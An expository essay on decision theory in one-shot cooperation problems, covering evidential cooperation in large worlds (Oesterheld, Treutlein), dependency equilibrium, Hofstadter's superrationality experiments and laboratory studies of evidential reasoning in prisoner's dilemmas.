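An unconditional instruction to cooperate is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, but a published program can make its cooperation conditional. Tennenholtz says his result gives an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". The condition protects you like a contract that takes effect only when both parties have signed, but no court has to collect a fine afterwards.

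The program also removes the problem that the traveller faces in the city. She can reconsider at the cash machine, and the theories disagree about what she should do then. Someone who submits a text-matching program makes her only choice before anyone reads it, and when the program runs, it only compares two texts and does not recalculate whether cooperating is worthwhile. So CDT can recommend submitting it, just as it can recommend paying for a lock on one box before Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast.

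All this assumes that the program you publish is the one that runs. If you could replace it after the other program had read it, you would gain $10 by switching to one that always defects. The other author can work this out as easily as Hume's farmer could, so your published program would give her no more reason to cooperate than a promise would.

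## Exchanging favours with parties who can never be met

People who live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them cannot make their cooperation conditional, as programs that read each other's text can. They cannot sign a contract, carry out a threat or even find out whether the other side did its part. Any reason they have to do each other favours must be that each one's choice is evidence of the other's.

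Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that we are in this position ourselves. A large enough universe probably contains many beings who think about such problems much as we do but want different things. If we give some weight to their aims when we act here, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours where they are. Later writers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. (The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, lists work on the idea up to 2025 in CLR's *Overview*, but does not currently count it among its research priorities.)

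In one of Oesterheld's examples, a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or spend the same effort on art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 to distant people who care about those things. Someone far away who cares about art lives among plenty of both art and suffering. Both would gain if each served the other's aim.

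The proposal assumes that many such beings exist, and that some of them reason about this problem as we do but have different aims, since parties with the same aims would have nothing to exchange. They must also care about places they will never see, because nobody in another galaxy can do a favour for a person who wants only her own comfort. Each side needs a rough idea of what the other wants and a way to provide it with little effort. Finally, each must treat the evidence its own choice gives about the other's choice as a reason to act.

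Oesterheld thinks the argument is weak between people on Earth, because they usually know too much about one another. He imagines a game played by post, in which each of 20 people either takes $5 or gives each of the others $2. A postal worker who is almost never wrong tells you that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Your own choice then tells you almost nothing more about theirs, so d is close to zero. You can't get such news about a distant civilisation, so your own choice is a larger part of your evidence.

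### From one partner to many

Suppose you can do either 1 unit of good by your own lights or 3 units by the lights of a distant party, and he is in the same position:

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You keep | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which b is 3 and c is 1. EDT recommends giving if d exceeds 1/3. CDT never recommends it, because keeping is better by 1 whatever the other party does. A causal theorist could not gain by binding herself in advance, as she could before Newcomb's predictor made its forecast, because nothing she does at any time will influence the other party.

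A d of 1/3 is a lot to expect of a stranger in another galaxy. Oesterheld's answer is that there may be a great many strangers. If your giving makes each of a billion agents just 1% more likely to give, you can expect 10 million more of them to do so. With many parties, EDT recommends giving when

Σ dᵢ × bᵢ > c

where dᵢ is your dependence with party i and bᵢ is what his gift is worth to you. If there are 1,000 others, each gift is worth 3 units to you and each d is 0.001, the sum is 3, which is three times the cost.

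Oesterheld adds that this is not a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge prize. If the agents decide mostly independently of one another, some extra cooperation is almost certain. But the 1% could instead stand for a one in a hundred chance that all billion agents reason exactly as you do. The expected number of extra givers would be the same, but you would be gambling, with a 99% chance of no extra givers.

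The sum also assumes that every gift benefits you. Suppose instead that each giver helps one recipient, picked at random from the n others. If you give, the probability that each of the others gives is still higher by d, but each gift has only a 1/n chance of reaching you. Your expected gain is therefore 3d for any n, and the threshold is again 1/3. The number of agents also cancels out in Oesterheld's sample calculation, where the result depends on how many parties each gift benefits.

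One gift can benefit many parties if they care about a cause, since more art anywhere benefits everyone who wants more art. But the loss from giving grows too. Suppose a million people want more art, a million want less suffering, and you are one of the art lovers. If you give, you should expect more of the other group to work for art, each adding 3 units, and more of your fellow art lovers to stop, each removing 1 unit. If your choice makes each member of the other group 0.1% more likely to give and each fellow art lover 1% more likely, art gains 3,000 units and loses 10,000, so EDT recommends keeping.

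With large numbers of people, your own unit becomes negligible, but the threshold remains. Your choices must be linked to those of people with different aims more than a third as strongly as to those of people who share your aims. Oesterheld doubts that our choices are linked only to those of near-copies, because people can reason about decisions in the same way while wanting different things. If he is right, the ratio could easily be above a third.

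### Dividing the gains between unlike parties

In these examples everyone has the same two options. If the parties differ in what they own or enjoy, it may be unclear what counts as making the same choice. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who own cakes and can send pieces to one another but cannot talk. Player 1 has a strawberry cake and a vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally.

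We can count a cake as worth 1 to a player if it is the flavour he likes less, or if he likes both equally. In Oesterheld's division, X, player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 gets one strawberry cake, and player 3 gets two vanilla cakes. In division Y, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, and players 1 and 3 get two vanilla cakes each.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
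| Everyone keeps his own | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Division X | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Division Y | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Everyone prefers either division to keeping his own cakes, but player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y. If player 1 sends his strawberry cake to player 2, he learns little about what player 2 will send him, because player 2 has no strawberry cake and no clearly equivalent option.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) concludes that the argument from common reasoning "breaks down if the agents are not identical". Identical agents have nothing to negotiate, because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense when both follow the same strategy, but agents that differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains. Armstrong therefore considers his theory incomplete without an agreed method for dividing the gains, and he assumes that such a method exists.

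Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the parties' values. If each party favours its own values, they miss out on gains. For example, two parties who count their own good double will each refuse to give up 1 unit to provide the other with 1.5, though both would be better off if both did it. But the shared weights are hard to choose because value has no natural unit. Multiplying all of one party's figures by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them dominate the sum.

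One remedy is to rescale everyone's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that this can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer in return. Their values already vary equally, so rescaling changes nothing. The sum of their values is highest when the first player makes the gift, which leaves him worse off.

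### Treutlein's model

Treutlein instead treats the problem as one of bargaining, although the parties never actually bargain. Each player is a civilisation in its own part of the universe. Its *type* consists of its values and what it is able to do, and it knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. Write p(t′ | t) for the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player's being of type t′, and u(t′, t) for what a player of type t′ contributes to the aims of type t under a given plan. With n players, the plan's expected value for type t is

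u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

where the sum runs over all the types, including t. This assumes that contributions from different places simply add up, which is false for someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings.

If n is large, a player's own contribution hardly matters. A plan then benefits her type if the expected gains from other types outweigh the expected losses from other players of her own type. Suppose there are two types, each player can do 1 unit of good for her own type or 3 for the other, and everyone gives to the other type. This plan benefits a player's type if she expects more than a quarter of the other players to be of the other type.

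The more you expect others to share your aims, the less you can gain from an exchange. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how fast returns on resources diminish. Treutlein compares two types with equal resources in a case where value grows with the square root of what people spend on it and a case where it grows with the logarithm. His formulas give these gains over acting alone, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

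| Chance that another player is of the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

To select a plan, Treutlein uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product

Π (xₜ − wₜ)^p(t)

where xₜ is what type t can expect under the plan, wₜ is what it can expect without cooperation, and p(t) is the type's prior probability. He illustrates the idea with two players who know each other's situation and count equally. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Every unit that either of them spends on Alice's aim is worth 1 to her. Spending y units on Bob's aim in one place is worth √(2y) to him, so the first units there do the most good. On their own, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. The product is greatest if each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aim and the rest on Alice's, which gives her 11.3 and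 him 3.85.

This rule never leaves anyone worse off than they would be without cooperation, wastes no gains, and gives the same answer whatever units the players use. Treutlein also thinks it is simple enough for distant thinkers to discover and settle on. He found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, though he admits that John Nash's fame may partly explain this. He is appealing to a focal point, and that appeal is open to the same objection as in Hi-Lo.

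#### Dependency equilibrium

The bargaining solution picks a plan but doesn't explain why anyone should carry it out. Treutlein therefore turns to a concept from *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007), which aims to make cooperation rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The concept starts with a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the players' actions. This distribution describes the players' beliefs, so their actions can be correlated in it even though no player's action influences another's.

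A joint distribution s is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that has a positive probability in s is at least as good, given that the player takes it, as any alternative would be, given that he takes the alternative. An action with zero probability has no conditional value, so the definition approaches s through a series of distributions s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, in which every action has some probability. The condition is

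lim V(a | sᵣ) ≥ lim V(a′ | sᵣ) as r grows

for every player, every action a with a positive probability in s, and every alternative a′. Here V(a | sᵣ) is the player's expected payoff under sᵣ, given that he takes a.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Gallow's payoffs, let the distribution sᵣ assign probability 1 − 1/r to mutual cooperation and 1/r to mutual defection. For every r above 1, a player can expect $100 if he cooperates and $10 if he defects. As r grows, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, though not a correlated equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, for players who believe their choices are independent.

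Treutlein adds private types to the dilemma. Each player can either cooperate, providing 2 units to each of two types, or defect, providing 3 units to their own type and nothing to the other. Any other player is equally likely to be of either type, and players of the same type always act alike. With only one other player, cooperating is worth at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, so even perfect dependence between the types would not make cooperating worthwhile. With ten others and perfect dependence, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18. With n others, cooperating is worthwhile only if the dependence between the types exceeds 1/2 + 1/n. This threshold falls as n grows, but never below one half.

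Treutlein also extends a result of Spohn's, proving that any definite plan is a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as in a Nash equilibrium. This covers the Nash bargaining solution, but it would also cover both ways of dividing the cakes. The concept shows that cooperation is consistent with certain beliefs about how the players' choices are linked, but not that anyone should hold those beliefs.

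### Estimating the dependence

Since nobody can observe distant civilisations, we have to estimate d by thinking about how their reasoning relates to ours. Oesterheld believes people are good at this in everyday cases. If Anna hurts her right arm and you see her bandage it with her left, you expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to use his right. You infer this from Anna's reason for acting. Similarly, if you give because the evidential argument persuaded you, your giving is evidence only about beings who would also take that argument seriously.

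As in the tickle defence, much of this evidence may reach you before you act. When you notice that the argument persuades you, you learn that it persuades minds like yours, so actually giving may add little further evidence. Spohn attributes the dependence between players to earlier causal contact, which distant parties never had. Treutlein suggests that similar reasoning could take the place of such contact, but leaves open how to tell whether two agents' decisions are linked.

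Armstrong points out that some beliefs about such links make themselves true. If two prisoners both believe that they will choose alike, both cooperate, which confirms the belief. If they instead believe that they will choose differently, both defect and so choose alike, which is a reason to reject that belief. But Armstrong notes that one can also see causal theorists as holding a self-confirming belief, that each will choose as if their decisions were independent. So whether a belief would confirm itself does not settle which one the prisoners should hold.

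#### Why expect the same bargain?

Choosing a plan is also circular, because you need to know what the others would do if you adopted it, while they are trying to work out the same thing about you. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft of Treutlein's paper, said this was related to some of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

The parties may not even agree on whom to include. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three players gets 3 without cooperation. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash bargaining solution includes player 3, who can do little for them, and gives the three players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so players 1 and 2 would rather leave player 3 out. The solution also depends on what everyone would get without cooperation, and it is unclear what that means for parties who never negotiate.

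Oesterheld replies that symmetry is a matter of degree, and the right choice can still be obvious if one party gains slightly more than the others. That seems a fair defence of favours that take little from the giver and help the recipient a great deal, since almost any reasonable division would include them. This reply doesn't justify larger sacrifices, where the size of each party's share matters more.

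#### Opposite choices

If some distant parties tend to do the opposite of what you do, your helping others is evidence that they won't help. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to matter much. If you learned that one distant agent had cooperated, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do, and there is no obvious reason why evolution would produce minds that reason as we do and then act against their conclusions.

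He adds that three agents cannot all be perfect opposites of one another, because if A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A and C match. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents (a measure of how much their choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For large n, this lower limit is practically zero.

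But the limit applies to the average over all pairs. Suppose two groups of equal size have different aims, everyone within a group acts alike, and the groups always do the opposite of each other. The matching pairs almost cancel out the opposed ones, and the average is exactly −1/(4(n − 1)), which the limit allows. This is also the worst possible case for an exchange of favours, since your giving would mean that everyone who shares your aims gives and everyone else keeps. Any argument that this would not happen must therefore rely on Oesterheld's point that such reversals would be hard to explain.

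### Hedging between the two theories

Someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT might give weight to both. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should then usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be correct. They say that when two theories conflict, you should hedge by favouring the one on which more is at stake, provided your confidence in the two isn't very different. An altruist cares about the good that like-minded people do elsewhere. Under EDT, the more such people there are, the more depends on her choice, whereas under CDT their number makes no difference.

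Let e be her confidence in EDT, and suppose that she measures value on the same scale under both theories. Giving is worth Σ dᵢbᵢ − c under EDT and −c under CDT, so on balance she should give when

e × Σ dᵢbᵢ > c

If e is 10%, her only partner is an exact copy and the favours are worth 3 units, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. That is less than the 1 unit she would give up, so she doesn't give. With 1,000 partners, a d of 0.01 for each and gifts that all benefit her aims, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 3 = 3, so she gives.

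The wager favours EDT, but EDT does not always recommend generosity. In the example of the art lovers, both EDT and CDT recommend keeping. The result also depends on the values of d, which remain uncertain. If even a tiny confidence in EDT were enough for the wager to work, a large enough universe could outweigh almost any confidence in CDT. This may be why the principle applies only when confidence in the two theories does not differ greatly.

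A post on the forum LessWrong rejects the wager, arguing that if EDT clearly gives the wrong answer to even one fair problem, it deserves no confidence and e is zero. The post's example is a blackmail problem like the one in which an evidential stock trader pays $100 million after receiving a letter. A commenter objected that by that standard no decision theory might deserve any confidence. CDT also has embarrassing cases, such as Utility Cycle, where it recommends paying $60.

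An infinite universe raises a further problem, because it could contain infinitely many like-minded agents. The total good they do might then be infinite whether she gives or keeps, so she could no longer compare the totals to tell which is better. Treutlein avoids this by assuming a finite number of agents, though he thinks a universe large enough for the argument is most likely infinite. He considers it plausible that a solution to the general problem of comparing infinite amounts of good would not change his conclusions.

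## Experiments with people: letters, students and voters

Nobody can check how a distant civilisation's choices relate to ours, but experimenters can ask people what they expect others to do and observe what they choose themselves. Both the expectations and the choices matter, because someone may treat her own choice as evidence of what others will choose without counting that evidence as a reason to act.

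### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty friends, inviting each to cooperate or defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. As Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, recounts, each friend's answer counted as a move against all nineteen others, and the magazine *Scientific American* paid the winnings:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
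|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| You defect | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

Each would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. The letter told them to earn as much as they could for themselves and not to consult anyone.

Hofstadter hoped that everyone would cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the question, it must settle it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. So rational players either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, and each would rather have $57. He called people *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, states the rule for symmetric games, which is to consider only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice and pick the best. He extends it to other games by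 repeatedly eliminating outcomes that give some player less than she could secure for herself, though sometimes no outcome survives.

A causal theorist can agree that all rational players reach the same answer but hold that the answer is to defect. The schoolchildren all get 39 because they do the arithmetic, not because they would like everybody to get 39. Hofstadter needs a further premise, that a player should give the answer she would prefer everyone to give, and a causal theorist rejects it.

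Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors earned $43 each and cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Martin Gardner compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem and defected with regret. Robert Axelrod, who studied cooperation in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators did not use Hofstadter's argument either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to list him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

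Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning that Hofstadter wanted. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and accurately predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against that group, so he defected. Buresh used himself as evidence about the others, but he held their choices fixed when he compared his two options, as CDT requires.

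An evidential theorist might have defected too. Suppose each of the others matches her choice with probability m, whichever choice she makes. She can then expect 3m dollars from each of them if she cooperates and 5(1 − m) + m dollars if she defects, so cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. If she had no idea how common cooperation was, she might consider every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely and regard herself as a typical member of the group. Her own choice would then count as a single observation of the group, and the usual rule for learning from one observation would put m at 2/3. She could expect a total of $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting.

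#### Doubt as evidence

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician who also argued for defecting, invented a game in which what players notice in their own minds gives them a reason not to cooperate. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who didn't push get nothing.

This is a stag hunt with twenty hunters. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with probability q, holding back has an expected value of $1,000 × q¹⁹, which exceeds $100 only when q is above 88.6%. Hofstadter thought it obvious that he should hold back, and Wolf said he would push without a qualm. Hofstadter then noticed that a slight hesitation could grow, because anyone who wavers has reason to think that the others are wavering too, and so wavers more. He called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected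 that it would affect quick thinkers sooner than slow ones.

#### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter also announced a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. A single postcard could claim any number of entries. He estimated that 10,000 people had read the column carefully. He calculated that superrational readers would each roll a die with 6,667 faces and submit one entry only if a particular face came up, for an average prize of nearly $520,000.

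More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 claimed one entry, 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of zeros. A few used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter could not tell which was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

He suspected that nearly everyone who named a number above a million expected to be the only one. But selfish calculation can also lead to enormous numbers. If the other entries total S and you claim k, your expected winnings are

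1,000,000 × k / (S + k)²

which is greatest when k equals S. Each entrant does best by matching all the others combined. Three or more entrants cannot all do that, so each has a reason to raise her number again. Anyone who claimed a googolplex, however, had made the prize worthless even for herself, so some readers were probably just enjoying a contest to name the largest number.

### Telling people what the other player did

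A better-controlled experiment varied what players knew. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes after learning the other player's move. In one of the games, each player got 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, and a lone defector got 85 while the other player got 25. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, give the rates of cooperation:

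| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

The same people made choices under all three conditions, and several other groups have since found the same pattern. Fairness or kindness can't easily explain it. A player who wants to treat a cooperative partner decently can best do so when she knows he has cooperated, yet people cooperated less than half as often in that condition as when they didn't know his choice. Decency might explain 16 of the 37 percentage points, but not the other 21. The same objection applies to team reasoning, since a player who cares about the pair's total should also cooperate with a known cooperator.

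Evidential reasoning predicts the drop in cooperation. While the other player's move is unknown, your choice can be evidence about it, and with these payoffs EDT recommends cooperating if you expect a match more than 57% of the time. Once you know his move, your choice gives you no further evidence about it, so EDT recommends defecting whichever move he made.

Shafir and Tversky prefer a different explanation, that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. Their companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, adds that someone may have one good reason for an option if an event happens and a different one if it doesn't. When she doesn't know which reason applies, she may feel she has no clear reason and choose something else. A player might defect against a cooperator to take advantage of him and against a defector to protect herself, but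 find neither motive compelling when she doesn't know which she faces.

Nobandegani and colleagues show that a selfish player with limited powers of thought could behave in much the same way. In their model, she judges her options by imagining very few outcomes, and may picture the other player differently for each option. If she imagines him cooperating when she considers cooperating, and defecting when she considers defecting, she compares 75 with 30 and cooperates. This takes no belief that the players are alike. If she knows his move, she can't make the mistake, and the model almost never cooperates. (People still cooperated 16% of the time with a known cooperator, so some other motive must also be at work.)

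The payoffs affect cooperation in a way that fits more than one of these explanations. In 1965 Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found that people cooperate more as an index of the payoffs rises. With the labels temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, the index is

I = (reward − punishment) / (temptation − sucker)

EDT recommends cooperation when m > 1/(1 + I), so the index also determines how alike two players must be. In Hofstadter's game, the index is 0.4 and the players must match more than 71% of the time. In the game with the payoff of 75, the index is 0.75 and the threshold falls to 57%. If people reason evidentially but differ in how similar they think others are to them, more of them will cooperate as the index rises. But Nobandegani and colleagues' model produces the same relationship without any evidential reasoning.

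They also cite findings that more intelligent people cooperate less in one-shot dilemmas and that deliberation increases defection. These findings suggest that most cooperators have not worked out anything like Hofstadter's argument. An experiment could test this by asking people to consider each of the other player's possible moves before choosing, without telling them which he made. Someone who would otherwise cooperate only because they hadn't thought through the cases should then defect, but a convinced evidential theorist would still cooperate.

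#### The same people and Newcomb's problem

Shafir and Tversky explain one-boxing in the same way. Most participants in their version of Newcomb's problem took only the closed box. People would presumably take both boxes if they could see that the closed one was full, or that it was empty, but when they cannot see inside they may not think through each case.

This seems to explain a student's quick answer better than it explains a considered commitment to one-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 77% of respondents to a poll on LessWrong were at least 80% confident in one-boxing. LessWrong is a forum that discusses decision theory, so many of its readers must have met the dominance argument and rejected it.

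Even if Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma have the same form, as Lewis argued, a person can consistently take one box in the first and defect in the second. Newcomb's predictor has an excellent record, but the other player in the dilemma may be a stranger, and the stakes differ too. Comparing the same people's answers to both problems would reveal little about their decision theory unless the experiment matched the reliability of the evidence and the ratio of the payoffs.

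### Cold water and votes

People may also choose an action because it would be good news about something they cannot change. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some believed that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others believed the reverse. Their tolerance tended to shift in the direction they believed was a good sign, although enduring cold water would not have improved their hearts.

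Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this as confusing intervention with observation. A person changes how long she keeps her arm in the water, then treats the result as if she had only observed it. They argue that this kind of self-deception depends on vagueness. They tested the idea in four experiments in which people tracked a dot. People can easily be vague about how much cold they can bear, but a decision to cooperate or defect leaves less room for vagueness, so the cold-water result may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma.

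Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment concerned voting. Students imagined an election in which they supported one of the parties. They were more willing to vote if they believed the result depended on turnout among the parties' supporters than if they believed it depended on unaligned voters. One vote has the same small effect in either case, but a supporter who votes can take her decision as a sign that her party's other supporters will vote too. If a million of them are each 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote given that she does, she can expect 1,000 more votes for her party.

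Outside the laboratory, voters tend to expect their own candidate to win. *Evidential Equilibria* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) reproduces survey figures for ten American presidential elections. In 1980, 87% of Democratic voters expected Jimmy Carter to win and 80% of Republican voters expected Ronald Reagan to win. In 1972, when Richard Nixon won by a landslide, 99.6% of Republican voters expected a Republican victory, but only 25% of Democratic voters expected a Democratic one. So people take account of public information, but not enough to make their forecasts agree.

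Election forecasts cannot show whether voters are projecting their own choices onto others or engaging in wishful thinking, because people usually vote for the candidate they hope will win. The two explanations predict different things in the prisoner's dilemma, where every player would like the other to cooperate. Wishful thinkers should expect cooperation whatever they plan to do themselves. But al-Nowaihi and Dhami report that cooperators put the chance that others will cooperate at between 60% and 70%, while defectors give the same range for the chance that others will defect, a pattern that looks like projection.

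People's expectations of others may match their own choices because the expectations came first. A woman who already expects others to cooperate may cooperate because she thinks it unfair to exploit them, and a man who already expects others to defect may defect to protect himself. The match therefore doesn't show that people decide what to do by looking at what their choice indicates about what others will do.

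### Changing how alike the players seem

If people cooperate because they see their own choices as evidence of what others will do, they should cooperate more with those they consider like themselves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives computer programs a number that measures how alike they are, but human players have to judge likeness for themselves. Krueger (2008) reports that most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, and have no firm expectations about outsiders. In experiments by Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami summarise, people reasoned evidentially about human partners but not about non-human ones.

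These findings fit evidential reasoning, but concern for others could produce the same differences in cooperation. People may care more about members of their own group, and few want to be generous to a machine. Making a partner seem more similar to the participant may also make the partner more likeable.

Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni sorted people by behaviour instead. They had participants play one round of a public goods game, in which each decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone in the group. They then grouped the three highest contributors together, then the next three, and so on, and had each group play ten more rounds. The top group contributed far more than the others, and in several rounds came close to the best possible result. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami take this as support for evidential reasoning. But people who learn that their partners are generous have other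 reasons to contribute, such as returning the favour or encouraging further contributions. Contributions fell sharply in the last round, which suggests that people had contributed partly because more rounds were to come.

Robinson, Sloman and colleagues (2010), in *Causality in Solving Economic Problems*, held the likeness fixed and varied its explanation. They gave more than 100 undergraduates hypothetical business decisions with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In every problem, a competitor had matched the participant's choice 90% of the time in the past. In one problem, for example, two banks each choose between dollars and euros:

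| | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
|---|---|---|
| You buy dollars | $1 billion | $50 million |
| You buy euros | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

The table shows your own payoffs. Buying euros dominates, but with a 90% chance of a match, buying dollars is worth $905 million under EDT and buying euros $210 million. In some problems, participants read that the competitor waited for their choice and based his own on it, so CDT also recommended cooperating. In those problems, 49% of choices were cooperative. When participants read that both sides had chosen independently from the same kind of information, 36% of choices were cooperative, and when they read no explanation, 34% were.

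The drop from 49% to 36% suggests that causal influence matters to some people even when the evidence is equally strong. But more than a third cooperated even when the text ruled influence out. The experiment isn't a perfect test of EDT, because someone who imagined she had already seen the shared information could conclude, as in the tickle defence, that her choice would tell her nothing more.

Participants also wrote down their reasons. In the two problems that gave no explanation for the match, only 12% and 4% of those who seemed to think they could influence the competitor chose the dominant option rather than cooperating, compared with 94% and 82% of those who mentioned a shared cause. Many cooperators may therefore have been reasoning causally from a false belief about their influence. But they gave these reasons after choosing, and an evidential reason is easy to mistake for a causal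 one, since "If I buy dollars, he will too" could express either.

### Evidential equilibrium

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami build a theory of games on the idea that people project their own choices onto others. They give each player a *social projection function*, which gives what she expects the others to do for each choice she might make. Someone who reasons causally has a constant function, because she expects the same of others whatever she does. An *evidential equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is best for her according to her own function. The players' expectations need not be correct. If they are, the equilibrium is *consistent*, and if everyone's function is also constant, it is a Nash equilibrium.

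In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 8 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other gets nothing. If you cooperate with probability p and the other player cooperates with probability q, your expected payoff is

4 + 6q − 4p + 2pq

For any fixed q, this payoff falls as p rises, so a causal reasoner defects. If you expect the other player to cooperate with the same probability as you, q equals p and the payoff becomes 4 + 2p + 2p². That rises from 4 at p = 0 to 8 at p = 1, so you cooperate. If only one player reasons this way, he cooperates and the other defects. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami think real populations contain both kinds of reasoner, which would explain why roughly half of players cooperate in many experiments.

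Their example assumes much stronger projection than people report. The game has an index of 0.4, so cooperating has the higher expected value, in the evidential sense, only for someone who expects a match more than 71% of the time. At the reported expectations of 60% to 70%, defecting has the higher value. At 70%, for instance, cooperating is worth 5.6 and defecting 5.8. Some cooperators no doubt expect a match more often than the average cooperator does, but judging by the average, most of them fall short of the threshold in this game.

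The reported figures also compare different people. Applying the theory to a cooperator requires knowing what she would have expected if she had decided to defect. She might, like Buresh, have kept the same forecast. Experimenters could ask each participant for both expectations before she chooses, though asking might change how she thinks about the problem.

Without such measurements, evidential equilibrium can fit almost any outcome. In one game, two people each demand a share of a cake, and both get nothing if their demands total more than the whole cake. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that any division of the whole cake in which each person gets something is a consistent evidential equilibrium for suitable projection functions. In their model of competing firms with equal costs, firms that expect rivals to match any change in output produce as much as a monopoly would. Firms that expect rivals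 not to react produce the ordinary Nash equilibrium output, and firms that expect a suitable change in the opposite direction produce as much as they would under perfect competition.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard evidential reasoning as a useful rule of thumb, but not as valid inference. Their example, which Quattrone and Tversky also discuss, is the Calvinist doctrine that God decided at the beginning of time who would be saved. Good works take effort and can't change the decision, but a believer may do them as a sign that he is among the saved. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami object that he would be better off not doing them, whether or not he is saved. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an evidential theorist will reject it here too. Evidence that people reason this way therefore can't show whether they are making a mistake.

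Experimenters can again reveal the partner's move to distinguish evidential reasoning from concern for others. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike earning either more or less than others. Suppose someone subtracts 0.3 from her payoff for every unit by which she is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 to her, less than the 8 she gets by cooperating. If she knows that her partner has cooperated, she should cooperate, whereas an evidential reasoner should defect. Shafir and Tversky's results fit the evidential prediction better, but they could also arise because people failed to think the cases through.

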